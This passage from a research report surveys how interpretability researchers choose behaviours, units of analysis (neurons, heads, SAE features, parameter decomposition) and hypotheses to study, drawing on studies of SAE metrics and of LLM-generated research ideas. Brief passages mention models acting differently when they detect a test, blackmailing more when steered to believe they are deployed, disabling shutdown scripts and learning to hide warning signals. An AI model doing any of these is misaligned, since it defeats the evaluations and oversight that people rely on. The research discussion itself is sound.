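More recent systems use a language model to judge what is interesting. In open-ended learning, where an agent keeps taking on new tasks with no final goal, it is easy to find tasks that the agent can learn but hard to find ones worth learning. *OMNI* (2023) chooses among them with a foundation model, a large model trained on vast amounts of human-generated data, on the theory that it has absorbed human notions of what is interesting. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds a second check. After a model proposes a task, the system retrieves the most similar tasks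 from its archive and uses a model to judge whether the new one is interesting by comparison. An interpretability agent could similarly judge whether a proposed behaviour is interesting compared with the closest published studies.

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) tested whether such ratings match human ones. They asked 63 people and 12 language models to rate competition maths problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. The models matched the average human ratings well, explaining between 48% and 78% of the variation across problems. For comparison, one half of the human raters explained 72% of the variation in the other half's ratings.

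The models agreed with people less than this suggests. Most models' ratings had a much narrower or otherwise different spread than people's, so they matched the average rating but not how much people disagreed. Reasoning models almost equated interest with difficulty, with a squared correlation of 0.9 or more between their two ratings, against an average of 0.47 for individual people. The models also did much worse on problems written by language models. Even the best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with human ratings, which could easily be chance. That is a bad sign for any system in which one model proposes behaviours and another picks the interesting ones, although the study is small and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

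The mathematicians who contribute to Mathlib, a large library of theorems written for the Lean proof assistant, list the main results of each file. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) fitted a weighted sum of features, such as the length of the statement and the depth of the results beneath it, to predict which theorems they list. Given one listed and one unlisted theorem from the same area, the fitted score ranked the listed one higher 78% of the time. A language model that saw only the statements did so 76% of the time, and the two combined reached 81%. The ratio of proof length to statement length, which some systems use by itself, reached 69%.

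Theorems whose statements were surprising to a general language model were less likely to be singled out, which should worry anyone who plans to rank behaviours by surprise. Data on how much later theorems relied on a result did not improve the prediction. This is encouraging because a score has to work before anyone has used the result. For definitions, however, later use was the best predictor, and the language model was barely better than chance. Choosing a behaviour to explain is arguably more like writing a definition, because the value of the choice lies largely in the work it makes possible.

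Much of the predictive signal Gangloff found also came from the proofs. In ordinary research papers, features of the statement alone were almost useless for predicting which results an author would put in the introduction, while features of the proof did noticeably better. Someone choosing a behaviour to explain has only the equivalent of the statement, because the explanation, which corresponds to the proof, hasn't been found yet.

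In a more hopeful anecdote, Goodfire gave an agent a genomics model and an SAE and asked for "interesting" features related to known biological concepts. The agent picked a ribosomal RNA feature that human researchers had already highlighted in a paper on the model. An agent's choice can therefore match an expert's, at least when the request points it towards known concepts, though the agent may have drawn on the paper.

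### Three behaviours, three winners

Suppose a team combines three of these measures in a weighted sum, as AM did. It is considering three behaviours of a chatbot: turning answers into bulleted lists, dropping a correct answer when the user objects, and acting differently when it recognises a test. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10. The last three columns give the total under different weights for frequency, surprise and decision relevance, in that order.

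| Behaviour | Frequency | Surprise | Decision relevance | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | Weights 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Dropping a correct answer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Recognising a test | 1 | 6 | 9 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 4.3 |

When frequency gets most of the weight, bulleted lists rank first and test recognition ranks last. Moving that weight to decision relevance reverses the order, and the third set of weights puts the middle behaviour first. The measurements are the same in all three cases, so which behaviour ranks first depends on how much the team cares about each measure. The score was supposed to replace that value judgement, but the team still makes it when choosing the weights.

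Choosing the scales requires further judgement. A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand conversations gets 0.01 out of 10 if the team makes the score proportional to frequency, but 4 if it subtracts two points from 10 for every tenfold drop in frequency.

A score can still rule some candidates out. If one behaviour is at least as good as another on every measure and better on one, it will score higher under any set of positive weights. The hard choices are among the behaviours that pass this test, as all three do here.

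The team could also learn the weights from past decisions, as Gangloff did. He found that one set of weights retained between 91% and 99% of the predictive signal for three different ways of singling out theorems, and that separate weights for each area of mathematics did not help. Mathematicians apparently share much of their taste. But weights learned from a community's choices can't show that those choices were good. Interpretability researchers also disagree more openly than mathematicians about what their field is for.

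### Starting from a goal or from general understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, would choose what to explain mainly by its usefulness. In a December 2025 post, the team said it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now thinks a project should start from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make artificial general intelligence go well. The team then looks for a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and tracks progress towards that goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from acting differently in tests, the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it.

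The team's main evidence is its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. Researchers got better at reconstructing activations with few active features, but nobody knew how much a given improvement mattered. The team says it learned far more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on sparse features to generalise better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

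This approach lets researchers follow their curiosity without a proxy task for a limited period, ideally two weeks, if they start somewhere likely to be useful, such as deception in deployed models. Afterwards they should find an objective test of what they learned or move on. But a proxy task only measures progress towards a goal somebody has already chosen, and the team offers no score for choosing goals.

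A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody can plan the most important discoveries this way. Newton and Darwin, the commenter argues, could hardly have said in advance how their theories would change the world, or limited themselves to ideas likely to prove useful within ten years. The post's best example lends this some support. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was deployed. When they did, it blackmailed more. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful while exploring.

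Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Google DeepMind adds that Lindsey's team has unusually good taste and early access to new models, which still have plenty to discover. These replies are reasonable for most researchers, and the Newton example leaves out all the curious people whose work led nowhere. But that doesn't mean a whole field should choose its targets this way, because a field can take some risks that would be foolish for one team.

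Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends those bets in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He wants researchers to aim for a full understanding of how networks work, which he compares to using a proper debugger on a program instead of scattering print statements through it. Each print statement gives a small and possibly misleading clue, while the debugger exposes several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to look very different from current ones, so a method that works for reasons nobody understands may stop working without warning.

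On this view, a simple behaviour in a small model can be an excellent target. Gao points out that each head in the indirect-object circuit has 64 channels. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons in total, although it trained new models designed to be easier to interpret. From a complete explanation of a model like GPT-1, researchers might learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. No column in the table above measures this kind of value, which depends on whether the explanation generalises. Researchers discover that only after they have an explanation.

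A commenter on Gao's post argues that full understanding is out of reach because models absorb more detail from the world than any person can hold. The commenter also argues that answering even one question with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that would change the answer, and asks why the work shouldn't be called pragmatic if Gao settles for explanations that are merely more robust than the alternatives.

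The best reply comes from another commenter, who argues that partial success could still be very valuable. Pragmatic methods tend to find a warning signal and then optimise against it, and a model can learn to hide the signal. Somebody who understands why the signal appeared has a chance of fixing the cause. The commenter also thinks AI systems may eventually do much of the work. Gao allows that full understanding may be impossible, but defends pursuing it as a big gamble that could bring large benefits. This justifies funding some ambitious work, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two simple behaviours in a small model.

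### The pull of what is easy to measure

Researchers often choose behaviours because they are convenient to study. The indirect-object task has a graded score, as many examples as anyone wants and an easy way to make matching prompts for patching. The task of completing a range of years has most of the same advantages.

Once someone publishes a circuit for a task, the task becomes even more attractive. Conmy and colleagues could check ACDC against circuits found by hand, and Haklay and colleagues could grade their agent against published explanations. Gao measures his team's progress against the indirect-object circuit. Each study adds another result to compare with, which gives the next team more reason to use the same task.

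This has some justification, because Gao's comparison would mean little if every team had picked a different behaviour. But the behaviours that worry safety researchers rarely have such convenient features. A model that disables a shutdown script does so over many steps, using tools, and may act differently on the next run. Google DeepMind says most existing techniques struggle in settings like this. It leaves GPT-2 small off its list of useful starting points because a researcher could too easily spend months on quirks that don't generalise. It also asks for a stronger justification from projects that use such models.

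Gao describes a similar pressure in the choice of metrics. Researchers use weaker tests because every current method scores zero on the strictest ones they can devise. A team that adopts a somewhat stricter test will probably report a result that looks less impressive for the same work, and Gao thinks the field should give more credit for rigour.

Automation could strengthen the pull towards behaviours that are easy to score. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* proposes to reward interpretability methods for being useful on later tasks. The results of these tasks should be hard to predict from behaviour alone but easy to check, such as which training example would improve a model most. An automatic filter can drop tasks that are hard to check. The proposal also rules out rewards from a language-model judge, since an agent would learn the judge's biases. These rules are sensible for a reliable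 reward, but they exclude some important targets before anyone has considered how much they matter. The proposal acknowledges that researchers may not be able to optimise directly for finding situations in which a model behaves badly, although this would be the natural approach to preventing scheming.

Learning the weights from published work would not correct this, because the literature already overrepresents convenient tasks. It would be better to treat difficulty of measurement as a practical obstacle and keep it out of the score for importance. Test recognition is the hardest of the three behaviours in the table to study. Lindsey's team found steering vectors that stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it was in a test but didn't make it blackmail more. Researchers also have to check that an intervention removes the recognition itself and not something else. A team that first discarded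 every behaviour without a clean metric would have excluded test recognition.

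## Is there a right unit of analysis, and could a score find it?

Once a team has chosen a behaviour, it has to decide what kind of part its explanation will refer to. Wang and colleagues used attention heads, and would have reached a different explanation if they had used neurons, SAE features or pieces of the weight matrices. A good score might reveal which description matches the model's natural divisions, if it has any. Otherwise, a score can only show which description suits a particular purpose.

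### Five ways to divide a network

Neurons and attention heads are defined by the model's architecture, so any two researchers will list the same 144 heads in GPT-2 small without having to train anything first. A researcher can state exactly which neuron's activation changed but often can't tie that neuron to a single concept. With heads, it is easy to state where information came from and where it went, such as from "Mary" to the end of the sentence. But a head can do more than one job, and a label like "name mover" describes only one of them.

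SAE features make it easy to name what a model is representing, for instance that a passage is about rugby. But they leave out whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and they describe the activations at one place in the network without showing how the network computed them. They also depend partly on the random seed used in training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that only about 30% of features recur when the same SAE is retrained from a different seed.

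A multi-dimensional feature is a plane or larger subspace that researchers treat as one unit. It can express order and distance, because two values inside it can be close together or far apart. But someone has to decide how many dimensions to allow. In the extreme case, all 768 numbers in GPT-2's residual stream could count as a single feature, which would reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining any of them.

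The last option is to divide the weights instead of the activations. In 2025, Braun and colleagues and then Bushnaq and colleagues proposed forms of parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original and aims for only a few of them to matter for any one input. This makes it easy to state which parts of the network perform a computation. But it doesn't show what the activations represent, so a researcher still has to find a meaning for each component.

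*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal, or canonical, set of units as unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). Neurons and heads are unique by construction but often not atomic. Researchers hoped that SAE features would do better.

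### Scoring a dictionary

Most of the available scores compare SAE dictionaries. As before, *h* is the activation, *z* the list of coefficients and *ĥ* the reconstruction.

**Reconstruction error** is the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction.

**The average number of active features**, usually written *L*₀, counts the non-zero entries in *z*.

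**Loss recovered** measures how well the model still predicts text when *ĥ* replaces *h*:

loss recovered = (*H*\* − *H*₀) / (*H* − *H*₀)

*H* is the model's ordinary loss, the average of −log *p* for the token that actually comes next. *H*\* is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and *H*₀ is the loss when zeros replace it. If these are 3, 3.5 and 13, the dictionary recovers 95% of the loss.

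**Description length** is the number of bits needed to send the activations to somebody else by means of the dictionary.

Reconstruction and sparsity trade off against each other. A standard SAE trains on ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁, where ‖*z*‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' sizes and *λ* sets how much extra error is acceptable for a sparser code. The activations don't determine *λ*. Optimising both scores at once doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary either. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature. We would learn nothing from that dictionary, because it would have a separate entry for everything the model ever computes.

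Loss recovered is closer to what researchers care about, but it depends on the baseline. The smallest dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained recovers 91.5% of the loss relative to replacing activations with zeros, and 87.6% relative to replacing them with their average. Loss recovered is also averaged over ordinary text, so a dictionary can lose a rare behaviour almost entirely and still score well. A team must also decide how many more active features it would accept for another percentage point.

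Description length goes furthest towards a single scale. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) imagines sending activations to a friend who will accept some error *ε*, and defines the minimal description length as

MDL*ε* = min DL(SAE), subject to Loss(*h*, *ĥ*) < *ε*

This correctly penalises the infinite dictionary, because picking out one entry from a billion takes about 30 bits. But somebody has to choose *ε*.

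Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and their results show how much this matters. The table below lists four of the dictionaries. The last column is a rough calculation added for this report. It allows log₂ *n* bits to name each active feature in a dictionary of size *n* and 8 bits for its coefficient.

| Dictionary size | Active features | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Approximate bits per activation |
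|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 620 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% | 830 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% | 950 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 1,080 |

With a maximum error of 3, the smallest dictionary gives the shortest message. With a maximum of 2, the dictionary with 3,072 features does, and with a maximum of 1.5, the one with 12,288 does. A program can find the dictionary with the shortest message for any limit, but somebody has to choose the limit based on what they want to do with the dictionary.

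### Seven days or one angle

The choice is harder when the candidates are different kinds of unit. Leask and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Engels and colleagues that a group of SAE features in GPT-2 forms a cycle when it reconstructs the activations for weekday names. In an idealised version, the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, so neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart.

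One description has seven features, each pointing at one day, and only one is active at a time. The other has a plane and an angle. Both reconstruct the seven points perfectly, so reconstruction error and loss recovered don't help in choosing between them.

Describing the days of the week as seven directions takes fewer active features than describing them as an angle in a plane, because "Tuesday" needs one active feature, while a point in the plane needs two coordinates. But the seven directions need a larger dictionary. In GPT-2's residual stream, they take 5,376 numbers to write down, while a plane takes 1,536.

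Description length could favor either the seven day features or the angle. Naming one of seven days takes log₂ 7 bits, or about 2.8; suppose the sender uses 8 bits for the angle. If the recipient already has both dictionaries, the seven features give the shorter description. If the sender has to transmit the dictionary too, at 16 bits per number, the angle's description starts 61,440 bits shorter and stays shorter for about the first 12,000 weekday tokens. If the sender also rounds the angle to the nearest day, the angle takes 2.8 bits too, and its description stays shorter for any number of tokens.

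Activations between two days change the comparison again. Reconstructing an activation halfway between Monday and Tuesday, perhaps from a text about a night shift, leaves a squared error of about 0.19 if only one of the seven features can be active. With two active, the reconstruction is exact. The angle can represent this activation without any change.

The two descriptions differ most in what they predict. A list of seven names gives no reason to expect that Sunday is closer to Monday than to Thursday. The directions of the seven features still contain this geometry, but a researcher who reads only the labels will miss it. The angle predicts that turning any day's activation by 103 degrees moves it two days forward. If the model uses this angle to work out which day comes two days after Saturday, the same rotation should shift its answer by two days from any starting day. Without the angle,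 an explanation needs up to 49 entries, one for each combination of starting day and number of days to add.

An intervention could therefore give a good reason to prefer the angle even when the dictionary scores don't, but only for explaining arithmetic with dates. A team that wants to flag every prompt that mentions Friday is better off with the seven features.

### Larger dictionaries don't settle down

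Researchers once hoped that a sufficiently large SAE would find a model's true features. Feature splitting, where one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one, was an early sign that this might not work. A feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting would not be a problem if larger dictionaries only added detail, but Leask and colleagues found that they do more than that.

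Their first method, SAE stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checks whether reconstruction improves. If it does, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so as a shortcut they counted a feature as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary, where 1 means that two directions are identical.

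Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new in this sense. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the 768-feature dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the new features to the smaller dictionary cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%. The pattern held at larger sizes and, with a lower threshold of 0.4, for two dictionaries trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, so the smaller dictionaries are incomplete.

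Some features in larger dictionaries look like combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active for the same blue square. The larger dictionary gets a better sparsity score, even though blue and square are the simpler parts.

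Sparsity can also cause a feature to miss some of the inputs it should activate on, a problem called feature absorption. A pig is always a mammal, so a dictionary with a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature would normally activate both on the word "pig". It can activate one fewer feature by learning "mammal except pig" instead. Similarly, a feature for words that start with S may work on 95% of such words and fail on the rest for no obvious reason.

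To look for combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, as if those directions were activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. To check the breakdowns, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the original feature out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

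This is good evidence that many features can be broken down, but weaker evidence that the model itself breaks them down. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the test was fairly easy because the other four options were random features. A model might also build "Einstein" from "scientist" and "German" in one layer, then use it as a single unit in the next. The meta-SAE's parts closely resembled features from an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that they aren't arbitrary. But that SAE was also trained to be sparse, so the two methods could share a bias.

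### What better reconstruction buys

A team doesn't need canonical units if its scores reliably pick out useful ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M, using eight different measures. Some resemble practical tasks. One takes a classifier that guesses people's professions partly from their gender and measures how much of the bias disappears when the SAE features most related to gender are switched off. Another tests whether the model can be made to answer that Paris is in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French.

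Reconstruction at a given level of sparsity turned out to be a poor guide to how useful a dictionary was for other tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, reconstructed less well than several rivals, but they did best on five of the eight measures within the usual range of 40 to 200 active features. Enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved reconstruction but made most designs worse at keeping concepts separate.

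No level of sparsity was best either. Fewer active features often made each one easier to interpret, while more active features improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active features as a compromise. They decline to combine their measures into one score because the weights would be arbitrary. The team choosing among chatbot behaviours had the same difficulty.

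The practical measures also have problems. Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, audited six of them in 2026 and recommends dropping two, the gender-bias test and targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether removing the features for one class leaves the others intact. Chanin built artificial activations out of 16,384 known features, so that a program could calculate how well each SAE had recovered them. On the gender-bias type of test, a dictionary made of the true features ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. On real activations, both tests could give lower scores to SAEs that had trained for longer. Two of the five wins for Matryoshka SAEs came from these tests, so the case for that design is weaker than it looked. The other three wins still stand, though Chanin didn't audit the absorption measure used for one of them.

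The remaining measures are better at separating very different SAEs than similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each. On many measures, a different variant scored best for each seed. Only 7 of 34 measures could tell the variants apart with confidence, and four of those were basic reconstruction measures. Reconstruction is researchers' most precise score for small improvements, but Karvonen's results give little reason to trust it as a guide to usefulness.

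The artificial test also assumes an answer to this section's question, namely that activations are sums of separate features, a few of which are active at a time. Checking which scores can recover those features is a sensible way to catch a broken score, but it can't show whether a language model is made of such features.

### Finding features in untrained networks

If a score detects the parts a model has learned, it should be much lower for a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and compared the scores. A separate control kept the trained weights but gave every token fresh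 random noise as input, even when the same token appeared again.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe them. They then measured how well the model could use each description to identify the tokens that activate the feature. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, and both scored far better than the noise control. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. Loss recovered isn't useful here, because a random network predicts text very poorly whether or not the SAE reconstructs its activations.

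A random network still treats the same word consistently, which may explain the result. Most words and topics are absent from any given sentence, and random layers may preserve or even strengthen this sparsity. An SAE can then find a feature that responds to "small" or "tasks", and a language model will describe it accurately, even though the feature comes from the text and not from training.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity spreads across different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features, while in random networks features tended to activate on only one or a few tokens. They claim only that average scores can't show whether an SAE has found what training adds, not that SAEs miss it. The gap in description scores was also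 larger in smaller models, and earlier work on chess found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

A different control randomises the dictionary and leaves the model unchanged. According to Chanin, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random features match trained SAEs on description scores, on detecting known concepts and on making targeted edits to a model. This is arguably a bigger problem for a team choosing among dictionaries, because a high score on these tests may depend little on what the SAE learned.

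### Natural parts or useful ones

The poor record of these scores fits two different views. One is that trained models have natural parts and researchers need better tools to find them. The other is that the right unit depends on the question, so there was never a single answer to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe a similar divide about explanations in general. Interpretability researchers often assume that a behaviour has one correct explanation, while pluralists in the philosophy of science accept several, as long as they serve different goals or simplify in different ways.

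Even under pluralism, some descriptions are better than others. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way but describe different computations. The weekday activations can fairly be described as seven features or as one angle. But "the model looks up one of 49 stored answers" and "the model rotates an angle" are incompatible explanations of how it does arithmetic with dates, and an experiment could show that one is wrong.

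The case for natural parts would be much stronger if methods with different assumptions kept finding the same units. It would also help if features stopped splitting and combining as dictionaries grew, or if interventions on the units predicted behaviours that nobody had used to find them. The results of Leask and colleagues are evidence against using SAEs to find such units. They are much weaker evidence on whether the units exist, and the researchers themselves are unsure.

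The view that the right unit depends on the question would gain support if different purposes kept favouring different units even as methods and measurements improved. SAEBench gives a hint of this, since different tasks favour different levels of sparsity. But the same pattern could appear if every current SAE only roughly approximated the true parts and different designs made different errors.

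For now, it is safer to assume that the right unit depends on the question. This fits Leask and colleagues' advice to train dictionaries of several sizes and keep whichever works best for the task. A research agent could do that automatically once somebody has supplied the task and a reliable test. Looking for natural parts is harder to automate. A program can count the units two methods have in common, but two methods that both reward sparsity may both find "blue square" only because they share that bias. Somebody has to judge whether the methods are different enough for their agreement to mean anything.

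## Can a machine tell whether a hypothesis is new and promising?

Once a team has chosen its units, it needs hypotheses about what they do. Hypotheses are now plentiful. The agent that Haklay and colleagues studied wrote three to five in every round. Testing one takes an experiment and, more importantly, a person's time to check the result, so a lab would like a score that picks out the best hypotheses in advance.

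The "best" hypothesis could mean one that is new, promising or true. A hypothesis is new if nobody has proposed it before, promising if testing it is likely to be worth the effort, and true if the model really works that way. Hypotheses often have some of these qualities without the others. When Wang and colleagues identified some early heads in the indirect-object circuit as induction heads, they were correctly applying a known idea. The suggestion that head 9.9 counts the letters in each name would have been new in 2022 but almost certainly false. A false hypothesis can still be worth testing if refuting it rules out a class of explanations. Only experiments can settle whether a hypothesis is true, but a scorer has to judge its novelty or promise before anyone runs them.

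### Checking whether an idea is new

The cheapest novelty score measures the distance between texts. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. A program compares the new idea with every known one and scores it by its closest match:

novelty(*x*) = 1 − max cos(*e*(*x*), *e*(*k*))

Here *e*(*x*) is the vector for the new idea, *e*(*k*) is the vector for a known idea *k*, cos is their cosine similarity, and the maximum runs over all known ideas. If the closest known idea has a similarity of 0.8, the novelty score is 0.2.

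Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, used the same kind of comparison to remove repeats. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in natural language processing (NLP), then dropped every idea with a similarity above 0.8 to an earlier one. This left about 200 per topic. The share of new ideas kept falling as the model wrote more, so another thousand would have added very few. The number left depends on the threshold, which the team chose after reading some sample pairs.

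Embeddings are a crude guide to what a hypothesis claims. "Head 10.7 raises the logit of the name it attends to" and "Head 10.7 lowers the logit of the name it attends to" differ by one word but make opposite predictions. An embedding model will probably place them close together, and a filter might then discard one as a duplicate. The filter might also let a known idea through as new because it is worded differently. For example, someone could describe an induction head as a part that finds the last place the current word appeared and repeats whatever came next. That description uses none of the field's usual terms, so its embedding may be far from those of the papers that use them.

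A model that searches the literature may recognise an existing idea even when it is worded differently. In Si and colleagues' system, a language model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, until it has collected 100 papers or searched ten times. It picks the ten most relevant papers, compares the proposal with each, and discards the proposal if any of them is substantially the same. This step removes only about 1% of proposals.

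Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* that this figure is too low. They gave 13 experts 50 machine-written research documents and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. Thirty-six were newly generated proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si's system, and 14 were examples that earlier teams had published to showcase their own systems. The experts judged that nine documents matched the method of one or two earlier papers step for step, and that another nine took a significant part of their method from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier papers' authors to check these 18 claims. The authors confirmed 12, or 24% of all the documents, and could not be reached about the other six. None of the copied documents credited its source, and those with a step-for-step match had already passed an automatic literature check.

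Experts who go looking for copying will find more of it than neutral reviewers, and the researchers who wrote the older papers had some interest in claiming credit. The experts saw no human-written proposals, so the study can't show whether people reuse ideas less often. But it shows that the automatic check misses many cases that a motivated specialist can find. The check has to retrieve the right paper and then recognise the resemblance. If the proposal uses new vocabulary, the queries will probably use it too, and the search may miss the right paper.

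The simplest option is to ask a language model how novel an idea is. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews focus on technical validity and cover novelty less than expert reviews do. A judge that rates ideas one at a time also can't detect when many of them are alike, so the paper compares the distribution of machine ideas with the distribution of ideas in human papers.

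An interpretability hypothesis can apply a well-known idea to a model for the first time, which makes its novelty harder to judge. Goodfire gives the example of Evo 2, a genomics model that seems to behave differently on the DNA sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. A machine-learning specialist might see nothing special about these sequences, but an agent with broad knowledge of biology would recognise them as the three stop codons, which mark where a protein ends. A literature search would return many papers on stop codons, so a careless judge would call the hypothesis known, even though the claim that Evo 2 has learned to recognise them may well be new.

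Goodfire's agent produced the opposite case when it picked out the ribosomal RNA feature, number 2812 in the dictionary, that was already in the Evo 2 paper. A working novelty filter would have rejected it. But the repeat was more useful than an unfamiliar feature for checking whether the agent notices what experts notice, provided the agent hadn't remembered the paper. Novelty matters a great deal to someone who wants to publish, but someone who wants to understand a model needs it mainly to avoid duplicating work. A known role is often the best first guess about an unfamiliar head.

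### From a good idea to a good result

The evidence for whether a hypothesis is new already exists, even if a search misses it, but whether the hypothesis is promising depends on an experiment that nobody has run. The result also depends on who runs the experiment, since a bug or a badly chosen dataset can make a good idea fail.

Researchers rarely learn whether the hypotheses they rejected would have succeeded. Suppose a score ranks 100 hypotheses, a lab tests the top ten, and four succeed. The score looks useful if only 4% of the other 90 would have succeeded, and useless if 40% would have. The lab can't tell which, because it never tested them. It could test a random sample of them, but that means putting scarce effort into hypotheses it expects to fail.

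The obvious alternative to automatic scoring is expert opinion. Si and colleagues asked 49 NLP researchers to write one idea each, and matched these ideas with machine-generated ones on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style so that reviewers couldn't identify the source from the prose. In nearly 300 reviews, 79 experts rated the machine's ideas more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84 for the human ideas. They rated them slightly lower on feasibility, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

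This result is weaker than it sounds. Most of the researchers had come up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in only the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on. The study released four machine proposals as examples, and Gupta and Pruthi's experts later traced two of them to earlier work, which the original authors confirmed. The reviewers also barely agreed with each other. When Si and colleagues used half of an idea's reviewers to sort the top quarter of ideas from the bottom quarter, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement by the same measure was 71.9% for language-model papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, where reviewers can see results.

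LLM judges did no better. The best of the five the team tried agreed with the experts 53.3% of the time. The same judge had picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time when comparing pairs of ICLR submissions that the team had rewritten as proposals. A lab that validated its judge on finished research would have badly overestimated the judge's accuracy on untested ideas.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then did something that almost nobody does, and had the ideas carried out. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one an idea, 19 from people and 24 from the machine. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores out of 10, before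 and after the work, were:

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The machine's ideas dropped much more in score than the human ones on every measure, and those differences are statistically significant. The human ideas scored higher afterwards on all four measures, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. For most measures, an idea's score beforehand was only weakly related to its score afterwards. For the machine's ideas, excitement scores beforehand had a moderate negative correlation with excitement scores afterwards.

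The reviewers' comments explain some of the drop. Before the work was done, many assumed that the method would succeed and rated how good the paper would then be. Afterwards, they could see when a method hardly beat a simple baseline or used a great deal of computing power. Six of the machine's proposals had also included studies with human raters, which impressed reviewers but were too expensive to run. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions. The machine's ideas were also chosen from the top of a noisy ranking of thousands of candidates, which favours ideas that merely look good.

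Carrying out an idea doesn't make it less new, so the fall in novelty ratings suggests that the early ratings must have partly measured something else, perhaps an unfamiliar name or a confident description. This fits what Gupta and Pruthi found, though the execution study doesn't show that the later reviewers recognised more earlier work.

All of these ideas were about prompting, which means wording instructions to a model, and the model that wrote them is now more than two years old. A current model might well produce ideas that hold up better. The finding that expert ratings before an experiment predict little about the ratings after it is less likely to be out of date, since it concerns people.

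### Forecasting which idea will win

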